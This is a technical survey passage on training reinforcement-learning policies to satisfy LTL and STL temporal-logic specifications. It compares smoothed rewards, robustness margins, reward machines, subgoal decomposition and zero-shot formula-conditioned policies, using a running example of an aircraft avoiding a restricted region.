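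Bozkurt and colleagues use a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how a small change in each action would change everything that follows. Ordinary propositions block this calculation. A small change of course usually leaves r unchanged, so the reward's slope is zero, but the reward jumps at the boundary of R.

They replace each yes-or-no proposition with a probability. If a proposition is true when some quantity g is positive, its soft version is true with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). The automaton then has a probability of being in each state, and the reward is proportional to the total probability of the accepting states. These probabilities and the reward vary smoothly with the aircraft's actions.

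Softening the labels changes the task near boundaries. Suppose an uncleared aircraft flies 3 metres outside R for 60 one-second steps. With g measured in metres, the soft labels put it inside R with probability 0.047 at each step. After a minute, the automaton's probability of not being in broken has fallen to about 5 per cent, even though the aircraft never entered R. Training on this reward would push the aircraft further out, which may be welcome, but the strength of the push depends on the units and on the function that turns distances into probabilities. Bozkurt and colleagues list that function as an additional setting to tune.

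They also give an upper bound on the difference between the soft and the exact score, but it looks too low for formulas with several propositions. It multiplies the chances of misreading each proposition, as if all of them had to be wrong at once, but in the example above, misreading r alone is enough to ruin the soft score. With three propositions, a margin of 3 and β = 0.99, the bound is about 0.01, while the flight along the edge of R would lose nearly its whole score.

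Bozkurt and colleagues compared two algorithms that use the simulator's gradients, SHAC and AHAC, with two standard ones that do not, PPO and SAC. The four simulated tasks involved a pole on a moving cart (CartPole) and three legged robots (Hopper, Cheetah and Ant). The robots had to keep their bodies above a critical height, return repeatedly to a safer height, accelerate to a set speed and then stop. Each algorithm had five runs of 100 million steps. Scores range from 0 to 1 and estimate the satisfaction probability.

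| Task | SHAC and AHAC | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | above 0.8 within 20 million steps | one run failed to learn | all runs failed to learn |
| Hopper | above 0.8 within 20 million steps | needed all 100 million steps | one run got stuck |
| Cheetah | above 0.9 | settled on a weaker policy | got stuck on poor policies |
| Ant | near-optimal, quickly | settled on a weaker policy | settled on a weaker policy |

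SHAC and AHAC differ from PPO and SAC in more than the reward used in this comparison, so Bozkurt and colleagues also ran SHAC and AHAC with the exact, all-or-nothing reward. Both did much worse in every task than with the smooth reward, mostly worse than PPO and SAC, and found no reasonable policy for Cheetah or Ant. When the formula specified only a single target, such as reaching a modest speed, all four algorithms scored above 0.9. These tests are good evidence that the difficulty came from the longer formulas and that the smooth reward overcame much of it.

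The method also works with reward machines. On two Cheetah tasks from an earlier study, it scored about 15,400 and 21,100 after three million steps, against roughly 8,300 and 9,100 for the best methods in that study. Both the learning algorithm and the reward differed from those in the earlier study, so the smooth reward may account for only part of the gain.

None of the four tasks involves an aircraft, and the method needs a simulator that can supply gradients. The scores are also computed from the softened propositions and do not separate broken rules from unfinished tasks. A score of 0.8 could mean that a policy enters forbidden states in one run out of five, or that it never enters them but is sometimes too slow.

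## Training on the margin by which a formula is met

Robustness is the signed margin by which a trace meets an STL formula. If the formula requires an aircraft to come within 500 metres of H, one whose closest approach is 600 metres misses by 100 metres, and one that never comes closer than 20 kilometres misses by at least 19,500. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure gives both aircraft 0. If training uses robustness as the reward, a policy can receive a higher reward for coming closer, long before any flight succeeds.

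Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, measured how much the partial credit helps. Their simulated agent moved on a small grid and had to keep returning to two regions, taking no more than two steps to reach each. They trained one policy to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula and another to maximise expected robustness, each over 2,000 practice runs. In 500 test runs, the first policy satisfied the formula 73.2 per cent of the time and the second 93.6 per cent. On an easier task, reaching one region within seven steps, both succeeded almost every time.

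By definition, no policy can satisfy the formula with higher probability than the policy that maximises that probability, so the first policy did worse only because its training was unfinished. Aksaray and colleagues attribute its slower learning to the difficulty, described earlier, of finding a rare reward by trial and error.

### What the policy has to remember

Robustness is computed over a whole trace, so the policy again needs some record of the past, such as whether the aircraft has received clearance. It also needs the elapsed time, because with 20 kilometres to go, a detour may be harmless at second 10 but make the aircraft miss its deadline if taken at second 500.

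Aksaray and colleagues supply the history by treating the last few states as a single state. Their method covers formulas with an outer "always" or "eventually", and the window of states must be long enough to evaluate the formula inside that operator. For "visit A and B every three minutes for ten minutes", the window spans three minutes. But with m possible states, a window of τ steps can take up to m^τ values. If the map in the running example had only 100 cells and the aircraft reported its position once a second, a window over the full 600 seconds could take 100⁶⁰¹ values.

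Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, replaced the window with one number, called a flag, for each timed clause. For "return to A within ten steps", the flag jumps to 1 at each visit and then counts down to 0. For "stay in A for ten steps", it counts up to 1 and drops to 0 as soon as the agent leaves. They compared the flag method with the window method on a patrol task with 36 grid cells. Both learn a table with one entry for each state-action pair.

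| Steps of history | Entries with flags | Entries with windows | Training time with flags | Training time with windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,900 | 17,000 | 6 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 5 | 8,100 | 1 million | 18 minutes | 290 minutes |
| 6 | 11,700 | 8.1 million | 24 minutes | exceeded the memory limit |

The policies trained with flags satisfied their formulas in 68, 82 and 84 per cent of test runs, and the rate rose as the time allowed between visits increased. But a flag records only whether a clause holds, not by how much, so the reward was again yes-or-no. Venkataraman and colleagues left robustness to future work.

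### Turning a minimum into a sum

Even with enough history, a standard algorithm adds up rewards over time, whereas robustness takes minimums and maximums. Aksaray and colleagues bridge the gap with the log-sum-exp approximation, and Venkataraman and colleagues give it for both cases:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))

min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −(1/β) log(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ))

The positive constant β sets how sharp the approximation is. The smooth maximum is between 0 and (log n)/β above the true maximum, and the smooth minimum is between 0 and (log n)/β below the true minimum.

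For 601 samples and β = 0.1 per metre, the error can reach 64 metres. An aircraft that circles H at a distance of 530 metres for the whole ten minutes has a true margin of −30 on the deadline clause, but its smooth margin is +34. Raising β to 1 cuts the largest possible error to 6.4 metres but makes the rewards more extreme. Aksaray and colleagues used β = 50 in their experiments, so in the yes-or-no version of an "eventually" task, a successful step earned e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹, and any other step earned 1. They warn that a larger β slows learning.

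Aksaray and colleagues then drop the logarithm to obtain a plain sum. With r as the robustness of the inner formula at each step, the reward is e^(βr) for "eventually" and −e^(−βr) for "always". They argue that this leaves the best policy unchanged because the logarithm is an increasing function. That is true for a single trace but not for an average over many. For example, suppose one policy always passes 400 metres from H, a margin of 100, and another passes at 300 metres half the time and at 700 metres otherwise. At β = 0.1, the closest step earns the first policy e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while the second averages about 240 million, although it misses H on half its flights. They also prove that smoothing makes the trained policy worse by at most about (log n)/β, but the proof relies on dropping the logarithm, so the bound can fail when outcomes vary from run to run.

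Expected robustness is a questionable target even without smoothing. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, avoid maximising it because it can favour a policy that has large margins on some runs but often violates the formula on others. Suppose one policy always clears R by 20 metres, while another clears it by 120 metres on four flights out of five and clips its corner by 10 metres on the other. The second policy has the higher average margin, 94 metres against 20, even though it violates the formula on a fifth of its flights.

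### The worst clause hides the rest

In the earlier example, the keep-out margin was 120 metres and the deadline margin was 150, so the robustness was 120. If the policy learns to pass 100 metres from H instead of 350, the deadline margin rises to 400, but the reward stays at 120.

Scoring a flight by its worst margin can push a policy the wrong way early in training. An uncleared flight that clips R by 10 metres and gets no closer to H than 5 kilometres has margins of −10 and −4,500, so it scores −4,500. One that cuts 2 kilometres into R and gets within 4 kilometres of H has margins of −2,000 and −3,500, so it scores −3,500. The second flight's reward is 1,000 higher even though it goes 200 times deeper into R. Training starts to push the aircraft out of R only once the keep-out margin becomes the worse of the two.

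A single second of the flight likewise determines each margin, so the rest of the flight has no effect on the score. Smoothing spreads the credit a little. At β = 0.1, a small change in the 120-metre margin gets about 95 per cent of the weight and one in the 150-metre margin about 5 per cent. For the early flight, whose margins are 4,490 metres apart, the keep-out clause still gets almost no credit.

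### Metres, knots and seconds

So far the margins for both clauses have been in metres. Suppose the pilot adds "stay below 250 knots", and an engineer measures the deadline by the time left on arrival. The aircraft clears R by 120 metres, peaks at 240 knots and arrives 40 seconds early. The last column of the table shows each margin divided by a scale the engineer has chosen, here 500 metres, 20 knots and 60 seconds.

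| Clause | Metres, knots, seconds | Kilometres, knots, minutes | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out of R | 120 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Speed limit | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Deadline | 40 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Clause that sets the score | speed limit | keep-out | keep-out |

Dividing a margin by a positive number never changes its sign, so the same flights satisfy the formula in every column. But the scaling can change which of two failed flights scores higher, and training depends on such comparisons. With distances in kilometres, an aircraft 10 metres inside R and 5 knots too fast scores −5 because of its speed, and the incursion has no effect on the score.

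In *ROVER*, a method for checking trained robots against STL rules, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) note that robustness is not calibrated across formulas, so they grade violations using separate bands for each setting. They call a violation severe below −10 in a racing game and below −0.5 for a small wheeled robot. Someone who trains on robustness has to make the same kind of choice before training starts, such as how many knots of overspeed are as bad as 100 metres of incursion. This is much like choosing the size of a penalty by hand.

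### Timed subgoals

A designer can avoid much of this by rewarding the parts of a formula separately. In *TGPO* (Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization), Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) observe that "eventually" leaves the time open, which makes progress hard to reward. Fixing a time turns the task into a sequence of ordinary goals.

Their software breaks a formula into two kinds of task. A reach task makes a condition true at a chosen moment t, and an invariance task keeps a condition true throughout an interval. "Eventually A between a and b" becomes "reach A at t", with t between a and b. "Always A" becomes an invariance task over its window. "A until B" becomes "reach B at t" together with "keep A true up to t". The software processes nested formulas from the outside in, passing the chosen times to the inner parts.

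TGPO easily handles "keep out of R and reach H within 600 seconds" as one reach task, with t between 0 and 600, and one invariance task. The full running example does not fit. Weak until contains an "or", which TGPO leaves out, and strong until would turn clearance into a subgoal, so the software would pick a time for it as though the aircraft could bring it about. The until formulas that Meng and colleagues tested instead require the agent to visit one region before entering another, which it can do itself.

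The policy receives the chosen times along with the agent's state, the clock, a count of completed subgoals and a flag for each keep-out constraint. Its reward has several parts:

- half the current subgoal's margin, at every step
- 20 points for completing a subgoal
- 20 points for completing all of them with no constraint broken
- a deduction, 3 points in most of the tests, when a flag shows a broken constraint
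- the robustness of the whole formula, at the final step

Choosing good times is a separate search problem. During training, the software draws half of its schedules at random and takes a tenth from a store of earlier successes. It draws the rest using a random walk that tends to stay among schedules with a high predicted reward. The predictions come from the critic, a network that PPO already trains to predict future reward. At test time, the software samples schedules, picks the one with the highest predicted reward and runs the policy once.

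Meng and colleagues tested TGPO on five simulated systems: a point moving in a plane, a wheeled robot, a seven-jointed arm, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot called Ant. The quadrotor, the only aircraft, is modeled with 12 state variables. The policy sets the force of each of its four motors, and a task lasts 100 steps of 0.1 seconds. Each system had ten formulas, half of them deeply nested. A typical formula for the point required it to visit one region within 90 steps and another between steps 40 and 80, while avoiding five obstacles throughout.

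They compared TGPO with five other methods:

- a recurrent network, which carries its own memory from step to step, trained on the robustness score
- an evolutionary search over policies
- gradient descent through the simulator on a smoothed robustness score
- the window method of Aksaray and colleagues, extended to store the whole trajectory
- the flag method of Venkataraman and colleagues

Meng and colleagues gave each of these methods ten attempts from every starting position and kept the attempt with the highest robustness, but they gave TGPO only one. TGPO still satisfied the formula in 86.46 per cent of quadrotor runs and 61.57 per cent of Ant runs, where most of the other methods stayed below 10 per cent. The window method came close to TGPO on the moving point, succeeding in 84.11 per cent of runs compared with TGPO's 87.53 per cent. Averaged over all five systems, TGPO's success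 rate was 31.6 per cent better than that of the best competing method.

They also removed parts of the reward one at a time, using the moving point:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robustness of the whole formula only | 11.73% |
| Robustness and constraint penalty | 46.85% |
| Robustness, penalty and subgoal bonus | 49.80% |
| Robustness, penalty and margin on the current subgoal | 84.59% |
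| All parts | 88.99% |

The first row is the clearest evidence against using a formula's robustness as the whole reward. The policy had the clock and the flags, and the dynamics were almost as simple as possible, yet it failed almost nine times in ten. The reward that produced the largest gain also used a margin, but it measured one subgoal at a time and was given at every step.

TGPO is not guaranteed to find the best policy, and Meng and colleagues tested it with at most five time variables. The quadrotor's equations of motion do not include wind. The success rates, like the scores at the end of the previous section, do not distinguish broken constraints from missed subgoals.

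### Clocks and tubes

Bozkurt and colleagues' reward machines for STL translate the formula into an automaton with clocks, so the policy's memory holds one entry for each running timer instead of a list of past states. The policy earns reward for being in accepting states, much as in the LTL methods of the previous section, rather than for the margin by which it meets the whole formula.

In five simulated control tasks, Bozkurt and colleagues compared reward machines with policies trained on a robustness reward, which used either a stack of past observations or a recurrent network as memory. The basic formula required the agent to visit two regions in order and stay within bounds. The reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1, and the other policies matched them in only one task. When the formula also required a return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit, the robustness-trained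 policies did much worse, while the reward machines stayed at or near the optimum. The methods differ in memory as well as in reward, so the robustness reward may explain only part of the gap.

Policies trained with strict yes-or-no propositions satisfied the formulas about as often as those trained with softened ones, but usually by smaller margins. So in these tasks, policies could learn to satisfy the formulas without a margin in the reward, but including it usually led to larger margins.

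In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026) measure the margin from a tube, which is simpler than the formula. The tube is a region that moves and changes size over time, and they construct it so that any path inside it satisfies the formula. For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward for being at x is k(r(t) − ‖x − c(t)‖), where k is a positive constant. The policy needs only the current state and the time. They trained controllers this way for a wheeled robot, a pole on a cart and a spacecraft.

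Their reward for a box-shaped tube can be positive even when the aircraft is outside the tube, because it adds up the margins in each dimension after multiplying each by a scaling factor that the user picks. In a tube 200 metres wide in both horizontal directions, an aircraft 10 metres outside the eastern wall but centred from north to south scores −10 + 100 = 90 with both factors set to 1. A fixed tube also can't account for a clearance that comes at an unknown time, so in the running example it would have to go around R on every flight.

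### Reading requirements back from a trained agent

All these methods require a formula whose numbers have already been chosen. Sakano, Mockler and Chen (2025), in *A Framework for Black-Box Controller Design to Automatically Satisfy Specifications*, instead trained a policy on an ordinary reward and then used STL to describe what it does. They used PPO to train the policy to drive a kart in the Super Nintendo game *Mario Kart*, as a stand-in for an uncrewed vehicle. The reward combined progress around the track, speed, staying on the road and a short lap time.

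Sakano's slides for the paper show one trained agent that left the road despite a penalty for doing so, and another that finished the course on the road. For the first agent, either the other rewards outweighed the penalty or training had not yet found a better path, and the trace alone doesn't show which. In both cases, the penalty did not work as a rule against leaving the road.

They then took a trace and wrote formulas with numbers left blank, such as "whenever the kart is turning, its speed is below *a*". A program called TeLEx fills each blank with a value at which the trace only just satisfies the formula. For *a* it found 44.16 metres per second, with a robustness of 0.004. It also found that the kart first exceeded 20 metres per second at about 32 seconds and that one turn lasted 23 seconds.

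The original requirement was that speed in turns "should be kept low". An operator can now decide whether 44.16 is low enough, which is easier than judging a neural network or a table of reward weights. But the figure describes only one drive and does not limit speed in later ones. The robustness is tiny because TeLEx looks for the tightest fit, so another run could easily go faster. Sakano and colleagues had completed only one loop of their design process and had not yet changed the reward and retrained.

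Sakano and colleagues took that step in *ROVER*, with three fixed rules for the same game. They recorded 100 runs, increased the penalties for speeding and for leaving the track, retrained the agent and recorded 100 more.

| Rule | Runs that complied before | Runs that complied after |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Return to the track within 60 steps of leaving it | 8% | 99% |
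| Do not accelerate until a sharp turn has levelled out | 87% | 95% |

Here the designers used robustness to decide which penalties to raise, never as the reward. It was not always informative. For the track rule, the reported averages fit a score of +1 for every run that complied and −19 for every run that did not, so the margin showed only whether a run complied, not by how much. For the third rule, violations became rarer but worse, with the average among failing runs going from −1.56 to −2.13. After retraining, about one run in six still broke the speed limit.

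## Policies that accept new formulas without retraining

The methods described so far train a policy for one formula. In flight, instructions can change within minutes, but retraining takes hours even for toy problems. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) needed about three hours on a fast desktop computer to train a simulated robot to move among coloured zones. However, their policy takes the formula as an input, so after being trained once it can follow formulas that were not used in training.

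Researchers have built such policies in two ways. Some feed the network the whole instruction, as a formula or an automaton. Others split the instruction into reach-avoid subgoals and feed the network only those. Each subgoal requires the aircraft to make one proposition true while keeping certain others false. Either way, a program has to track what the flight has already achieved.

### Rewriting the instruction during the flight

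One way to keep track is formula progression. After every step, a program takes the set of propositions that are true and replaces the formula with one that the rest of the flight must satisfy. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, use these rules:

| Formula | What it becomes after one step |
|---|---|
| p | true if p is in the set, false if not |
| ¬φ | "not" applied to whatever φ becomes |
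| φ ∧ ψ | what φ becomes, and what ψ becomes |
| X φ | φ |
| φ U ψ | what ψ becomes, or else what φ becomes together with φ U ψ |

The formula "φ until ψ" requires that either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and the whole requirement carries over to the next step. Weak until follows the same rule. F h becomes true if h holds now and otherwise stays unchanged.

Applied to the untimed running example, (¬r W c) ∧ F h, the rules give one of five results:

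| Propositions true at this step | What remains | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|
| none | (¬r W c) ∧ F h | waiting |
| c | F h | cleared |
| h | ¬r W c | at H uncleared |
| c and h | true | done |
| r | false | broken |

The remaining formulas correspond exactly to the five states of the automaton built earlier. If clearance arrives at second 240, the remaining formula reduces to F h, which no longer contains R, so the policy may fly through R.

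The remaining formula is an ordinary one, so a pilot can amend it. Suppose at second 300 a controller closes another area, S, and sends the aircraft to holding point K instead of H. The program deletes F h, and the policy's new input is F k ∧ G ¬s.

If the controller withdraws a clearance, someone has to add a new keep-out clause because progression has already deleted the old one. The form given earlier for clearances that can lapse, G (r → c), avoids this because progression keeps the rule after every legal step.

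An area S can also close while the aircraft is inside it. G ¬s then becomes false at the next step, before anyone can react. The controller presumably means "leave S and then stay out", which is F G ¬s with a time limit for leaving.

Vaezipoor and colleagues give a reward of +1 when the formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false, and either result ends the training run. In the running example, an aircraft that reaches H legally but never receives clearance earns nothing, because ¬r W c stays open forever. The proposition d, "no more than 600 seconds have passed", can settle both parts:

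(¬r U (c ∨ ¬d)) ∧ (d U (h ∧ d))

The aircraft must now stay out of R until clearance comes or the time is up, and must reach H while time remains. Strong until causes no problem here because the 600 seconds are certain to run out. The simpler clause F (h ∧ d) would remain unresolved after the deadline, because the rewriting rules treat propositions as unrelated and cannot rule out that d becomes true again. As before, the policy must also observe the clock.

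### Feeding the network the whole instruction

LTL2Action turns the remaining formula into a graph, with a node for each operator and proposition and a link from each part to the operator above it. A graph neural network passes information up the links until the top node holds a list of numbers that represents the whole formula. The policy receives this list along with its observation of the world.

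The network has to learn what "until" and "eventually" mean by trial and error. Vaezipoor and colleagues speed this up by first training the formula-reading part in a world with a single state, where each action makes one proposition true. The aim is to turn the formula into "true" in as few steps as possible. This training needs no simulated robot, and the trained part can then be used in any agent given the same kinds of formula.

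They tested the design on a 7-by-7 grid where 12 letters appear twice each and the agent must visit some letters while avoiding others. The program drew tasks from more than 970 million possible formulas, so the agent had seen few of them before. The agent scored 0.98 out of 1 on average, and its score stayed the same when the formulas were nested up to six deep, compared with three in training. The score fell to 0.57 when tasks had three parts to complete in parallel instead of two. An agent with a recurrent network that read the original formula, without progression, scored only 0.32 on the familiar kind of task and about zero on the deeper ones.

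RAD-embeddings, the method of *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the policy an automaton instead of a formula. The training automata start as chains of reach-avoid subgoals and are then altered at random for variety. As in LTL2Action, the network first trains in an environment with a single state.

Neither RAD-embeddings nor LTL2Action can handle a patrol that never ends. The automata in RAD-embeddings accept only finite traces. A patrol formula never progresses to true, so LTL2Action would never reward it.

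### Splitting the instruction into subgoals

A network that takes a whole formula as input may fail when the formula is unlike its training examples. But almost any instruction can be broken into steps that each require reaching one place while avoiding another, and a policy that can carry out each step reliably could follow long instructions.

GCRL-LTL, by Qiu, Mao and Zhu (2023), trains a policy to reach single propositions. For a new formula, it searches the formula's automaton for a promising route to acceptance and gives the policy the goals along that route. DeepLTL, by Jackermeier and Abate (2024), instead gives the policy a whole sequence of subgoals so it can prepare for later ones. Training starts with short sequences and moves to longer ones, up to a fixed length.

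Vaezipoor and colleagues use an example to show why later subgoals matter. Two rooms each contain a blue square. One room also has a red square and the other has a green one, and both doors lock behind the agent. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". A policy told only to go to blue picks the wrong room half the time and cannot get out.

### How GenZ-LTL works

GenZ-LTL, a method by Guo and colleagues, gives the policy only the current subgoal. A program translates the formula into a Büchi automaton and searches it for paths to an accepting state that the run can revisit forever. From the current automaton state, any set of propositions that moves the run along such a path is a possible goal, and the policy should avoid any set that moves the run off all of these paths.

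In the waiting state of the running example, if H lies outside R, the sets {h}, {c}, {c, h} and {c, r} all move the automaton forward, while {r} leads to the broken state. A designer could remove the three sets that contain c, since the aircraft cannot grant itself clearance, which leaves "reach H, avoid R".

When clearance arrives, the automaton moves to the cleared state, and the subgoal becomes "reach H" with nothing to avoid. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) applies the same principle to a related method. Whenever the agent's progress or an outside event changes the automaton's state, the program recomputes the route and updates the policy's input.

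An explicit code for every possible subgoal would need n + 2ⁿ bits for n propositions, or 1,034 bits for ten. Guo and colleagues avoid this by merging sensor readings to simplify the observations. Their robot measures its distance to zones of each colour in many directions. The program gives the policy one set of distances for the goal and another for the nearest forbidden zone in each direction, whatever its colour. For an aircraft, the distances to a newly closed area would be merged into the second set. However, the method needs the same kind of reading for every proposition, and a proposition such as "the aircraft has clearance" has no distance or direction.

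**Avoidance as a constraint.** Entering a forbidden zone breaks the formula for good, so GenZ-LTL does not treat it as a fixed penalty to weigh against the reward. It trains two value functions:

- V_r estimates the discounted reward for reaching the goal.
- V_h estimates the worst moment still to come. Each step counts as +1 inside a forbidden zone and −1 outside, and V_h is the highest of these values.

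An aircraft 200 metres from R, heading straight for it and needing 300 metres to turn away, is still legal, but its V_h is already +1. From states where some policy could stay legal, training aims to maximise V_r while keeping V_h at or below zero. From all other states, it aims to minimise V_h.

The category each state belongs to is not known in advance, so GenZ-LTL learns a separate penalty weight, λ, for each state and raises it where the policy breaks the constraint. This avoids having to choose one penalty by hand, but it gives no guarantee. Neural networks estimate all these quantities, and GenZ-LTL does not separately check the policy's actions in flight.

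If several subgoals would make progress, the program picks the one with the highest V_r − λV_h. Suppose the pilot would accept either H or K, and K is closer but lies behind a narrow gap beside R. K has V_r = 0.8, V_h = 0.2 and λ = 2, so it scores 0.4. H has V_r = 0.6, V_h = −0.9 and λ = 0.1, so it scores 0.69, and the aircraft heads for H.

**Giving up on a subgoal.** Guo and colleagues tested what agents do when a subgoal turns out to be impossible. Their task allowed the agent either to stand in the blue and green zones at once or to reach magenta. The blue and green zones were closer but did not overlap. Agents using the other methods tended to get stuck, while GenZ-LTL switched to magenta after a timeout. It avoided the forbidden zone throughout, so the failed attempt did not violate the formula.

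The timeout is the longest time any subgoal took at the end of training, plus a margin. If that time were 400 seconds and the margin 25 per cent, an aircraft with a 600-second limit would have only 100 seconds left for the alternative. None of the tested formulas contained a deadline.

When the training program draws a new subgoal during a run, it never forbids the zone the agent is already in. The policy therefore gets no practice at leaving a zone that has just become forbidden, which an amendment might require.

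### Five methods compared

Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with the four other methods in two environments, the letter grid and ZoneEnv, a flat, walled area where a robot steers and accelerates among coloured zones. They used five random seeds and 100 runs per seed for each formula. A run could satisfy the formula, violate it or reach the time limit without doing either.

The same four researchers repeated the comparison with new formulas in the benchmark *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026). The table shows average rates on the four harder ZoneEnv formulas from 2025 and on the benchmark's ZoneEnv formulas of a type not used in training.

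| Method | 2025: satisfied | violated | neither | 2026: satisfied | violated | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| LTL2Action | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

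(LTL2Action's four individual success rates from 2025 average 0.16, not the reported 0.12, but it comes last either way.)

GCRL-LTL and RAD-embeddings had the same success rate in 2025, but when RAD-embeddings failed, it nearly always ran out of time, while GCRL-LTL violated the formula in about one run in eleven. Most pilots would prefer RAD-embeddings for a keep-out instruction, even though it is slower.

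The 2025 violation rates are lower partly because of the formulas. Three of the four begin with "eventually", so an agent that enters a forbidden zone can restart that part of the task. Only the remaining formula, which begins "stay out of magenta and yellow until you reach blue", can be permanently violated. Its violation rate was 0.49 for LTL2Action, 0.12 for DeepLTL, 0.02 for RAD-embeddings and 0.01 for GenZ-LTL. GCRL-LTL has rates of 0.08 to 0.11 on the other three formulas, so its count seems to include incursions that a run could still have recovered from.

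All five of the benchmark's formulas in this group can be permanently violated. RAD-embeddings violated them in 15 per cent of runs, so its near-zero average violation rate in 2025 was weak evidence of safety. GenZ-LTL's violation rate stayed at about 1 per cent.

Guo and colleagues also tested three methods on endless tasks, using runs of 10,000 steps, ten times as long as in training. No finite run can complete such a task, so the table gives only violation rates.

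| ZoneEnv task | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep visiting blue and green; never enter yellow or magenta | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Keep visiting blue, yellow and green; never enter magenta | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Settle in yellow; never enter the other colours | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Part of the increase comes from longer exposure. If the risk per step were constant, a violation rate of 0.39 over 10,000 steps would correspond to about 0.05 over a run of the training length, and 0.07 would correspond to less than 0.01. On the first task, GenZ-LTL's non-violating runs completed about 55 rounds, compared with 30 for each of the others, so its lower violation rate did not come from moving less.

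GenZ-LTL's advantage could come from the constraint, the simpler observations, or both. In a test with a forbidden zone between the robot and its goal, a version with only the constraint was safer than DeepLTL, and adding the simpler observations improved it further.

### When the nearest goal is the wrong one

Choosing one subgoal at a time can still leave an aircraft unable to satisfy the formula. Suppose an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second must pass over either A or B and then reach H within 600 seconds. A is 5 kilometres to the west, B is 15 kilometres to the east, and H is 55 kilometres to the east. A policy that chooses the closer first subgoal goes to A. The flight to H via A takes 650 seconds, while the flight via B takes 550.

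Guo and colleagues acknowledge that GenZ-LTL reports failure when it runs out of subgoals, even though a different earlier choice might have worked. They suggest trying other sequences of subgoals if the agent can restart in the same environment, but an aircraft in flight cannot restart.

The tests in the 2025 paper contain little that would expose this weakness. In a later version of *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) added a trap to ZoneEnv that makes all the green zones disappear the first time the robot enters a purple zone. On three tasks that required this kind of foresight, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49, 65 and 51 per cent of runs, while DeepLTL, whose policy also receives later subgoals, succeeded in 88, 89 and 78 per cent.

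Their own method, StructLTL, reached 94, 94 and 92 per cent. It also gives the policy a sequence of subgoals, but writes each one as a short logical formula, such as "a and not c" in place of a list of four combinations of the propositions a, b, c and d. An attention mechanism lets later subgoals influence how the policy pursues the current one, giving less weight to those further ahead.

On the other five finite ZoneEnv tasks, GenZ-LTL and StructLTL both succeeded in at least 92 per cent of runs, and GenZ-LTL usually needed fewer steps. So looking one step ahead is enough when no choice rules out a later one. That condition is risky to assume for aircraft, which face fuel limits, deadlines and one-way routes.

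Jackermeier and colleagues also built a warehouse environment in which a robot carries crates and vases between regions. "Carrying a crate" is a proposition without a location, like "cleared into R", so GenZ-LTL could not use its simpler observations. On ten finite tasks in the warehouse, StructLTL succeeded in 80 to 99 per cent of runs, while a version of GenZ-LTL without those observations succeeded in 6 to 99 per cent.

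### From coloured zones to a quadcopter

None of the environments in these comparisons includes an aircraft. The letter grid wraps around at its edges, and the standard ZoneEnv robot moves on a flat plane. An aeroplane cannot stop and wait for a better option, and it needs room to turn, so it can reach a point where a violation is unavoidable much sooner than a slow robot.

On the benchmark, the methods' success fell and violations rose when Guo and colleagues replaced the simple robot with a wheeled one and then a four-legged one, when they replaced distance readings with camera images, and when the zones moved. They describe their worlds as relatively abstract and call for environments closer to real applications.

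Like the single-formula methods, all five rely on a correct labelling function. LTL2Action also learns a fixed set of propositions, although Vaezipoor and colleagues report early experiments in which describing propositions differently let the agent handle new ones.

*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds an STL formula as a third input to a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written task into movements. In the tests, a simulated DJI Mavic 2 Pro quadcopter had to visit target regions in a warehouse in a set order while also meeting the formula's requirements on its position over time.

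They trained the model in several stages:

1. A graph network learned to represent formulas by predicting the robustness of recorded flights.
2. The full model imitated flights that satisfied the given formula.
3. It then learned from pairs of flights with the same task and formula, one satisfying the formula and one violating it, to prefer the satisfying flight.

| Formulas in the test | Formula satisfied, without the formula as input | Formula satisfied, Logic-VLA | Written task completed, Logic-VLA |
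|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 41.3% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| Familiar structure, new numbers | 50.0% | 74.8% | 92.2% |
| New structure | 56.8% | 82.0% | 87.5% |

The first column shows how often the quadcopter satisfied the formula by chance while doing its written task. These rates also suggest that the formulas with new structures were easier, which would explain why Logic-VLA did as well on them as on familiar ones. Performance on the written task was at most 1.8 percentage points lower than that of the version that did not receive the formula.

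Training directly for high robustness hurt performance much more. With a strong weight on robustness, the quadcopter satisfied 78.8 per cent of the formulas seen in training but completed only 45.0 per cent of the written tasks. Wang and colleagues attributed this to changing the flight more than the formula required.

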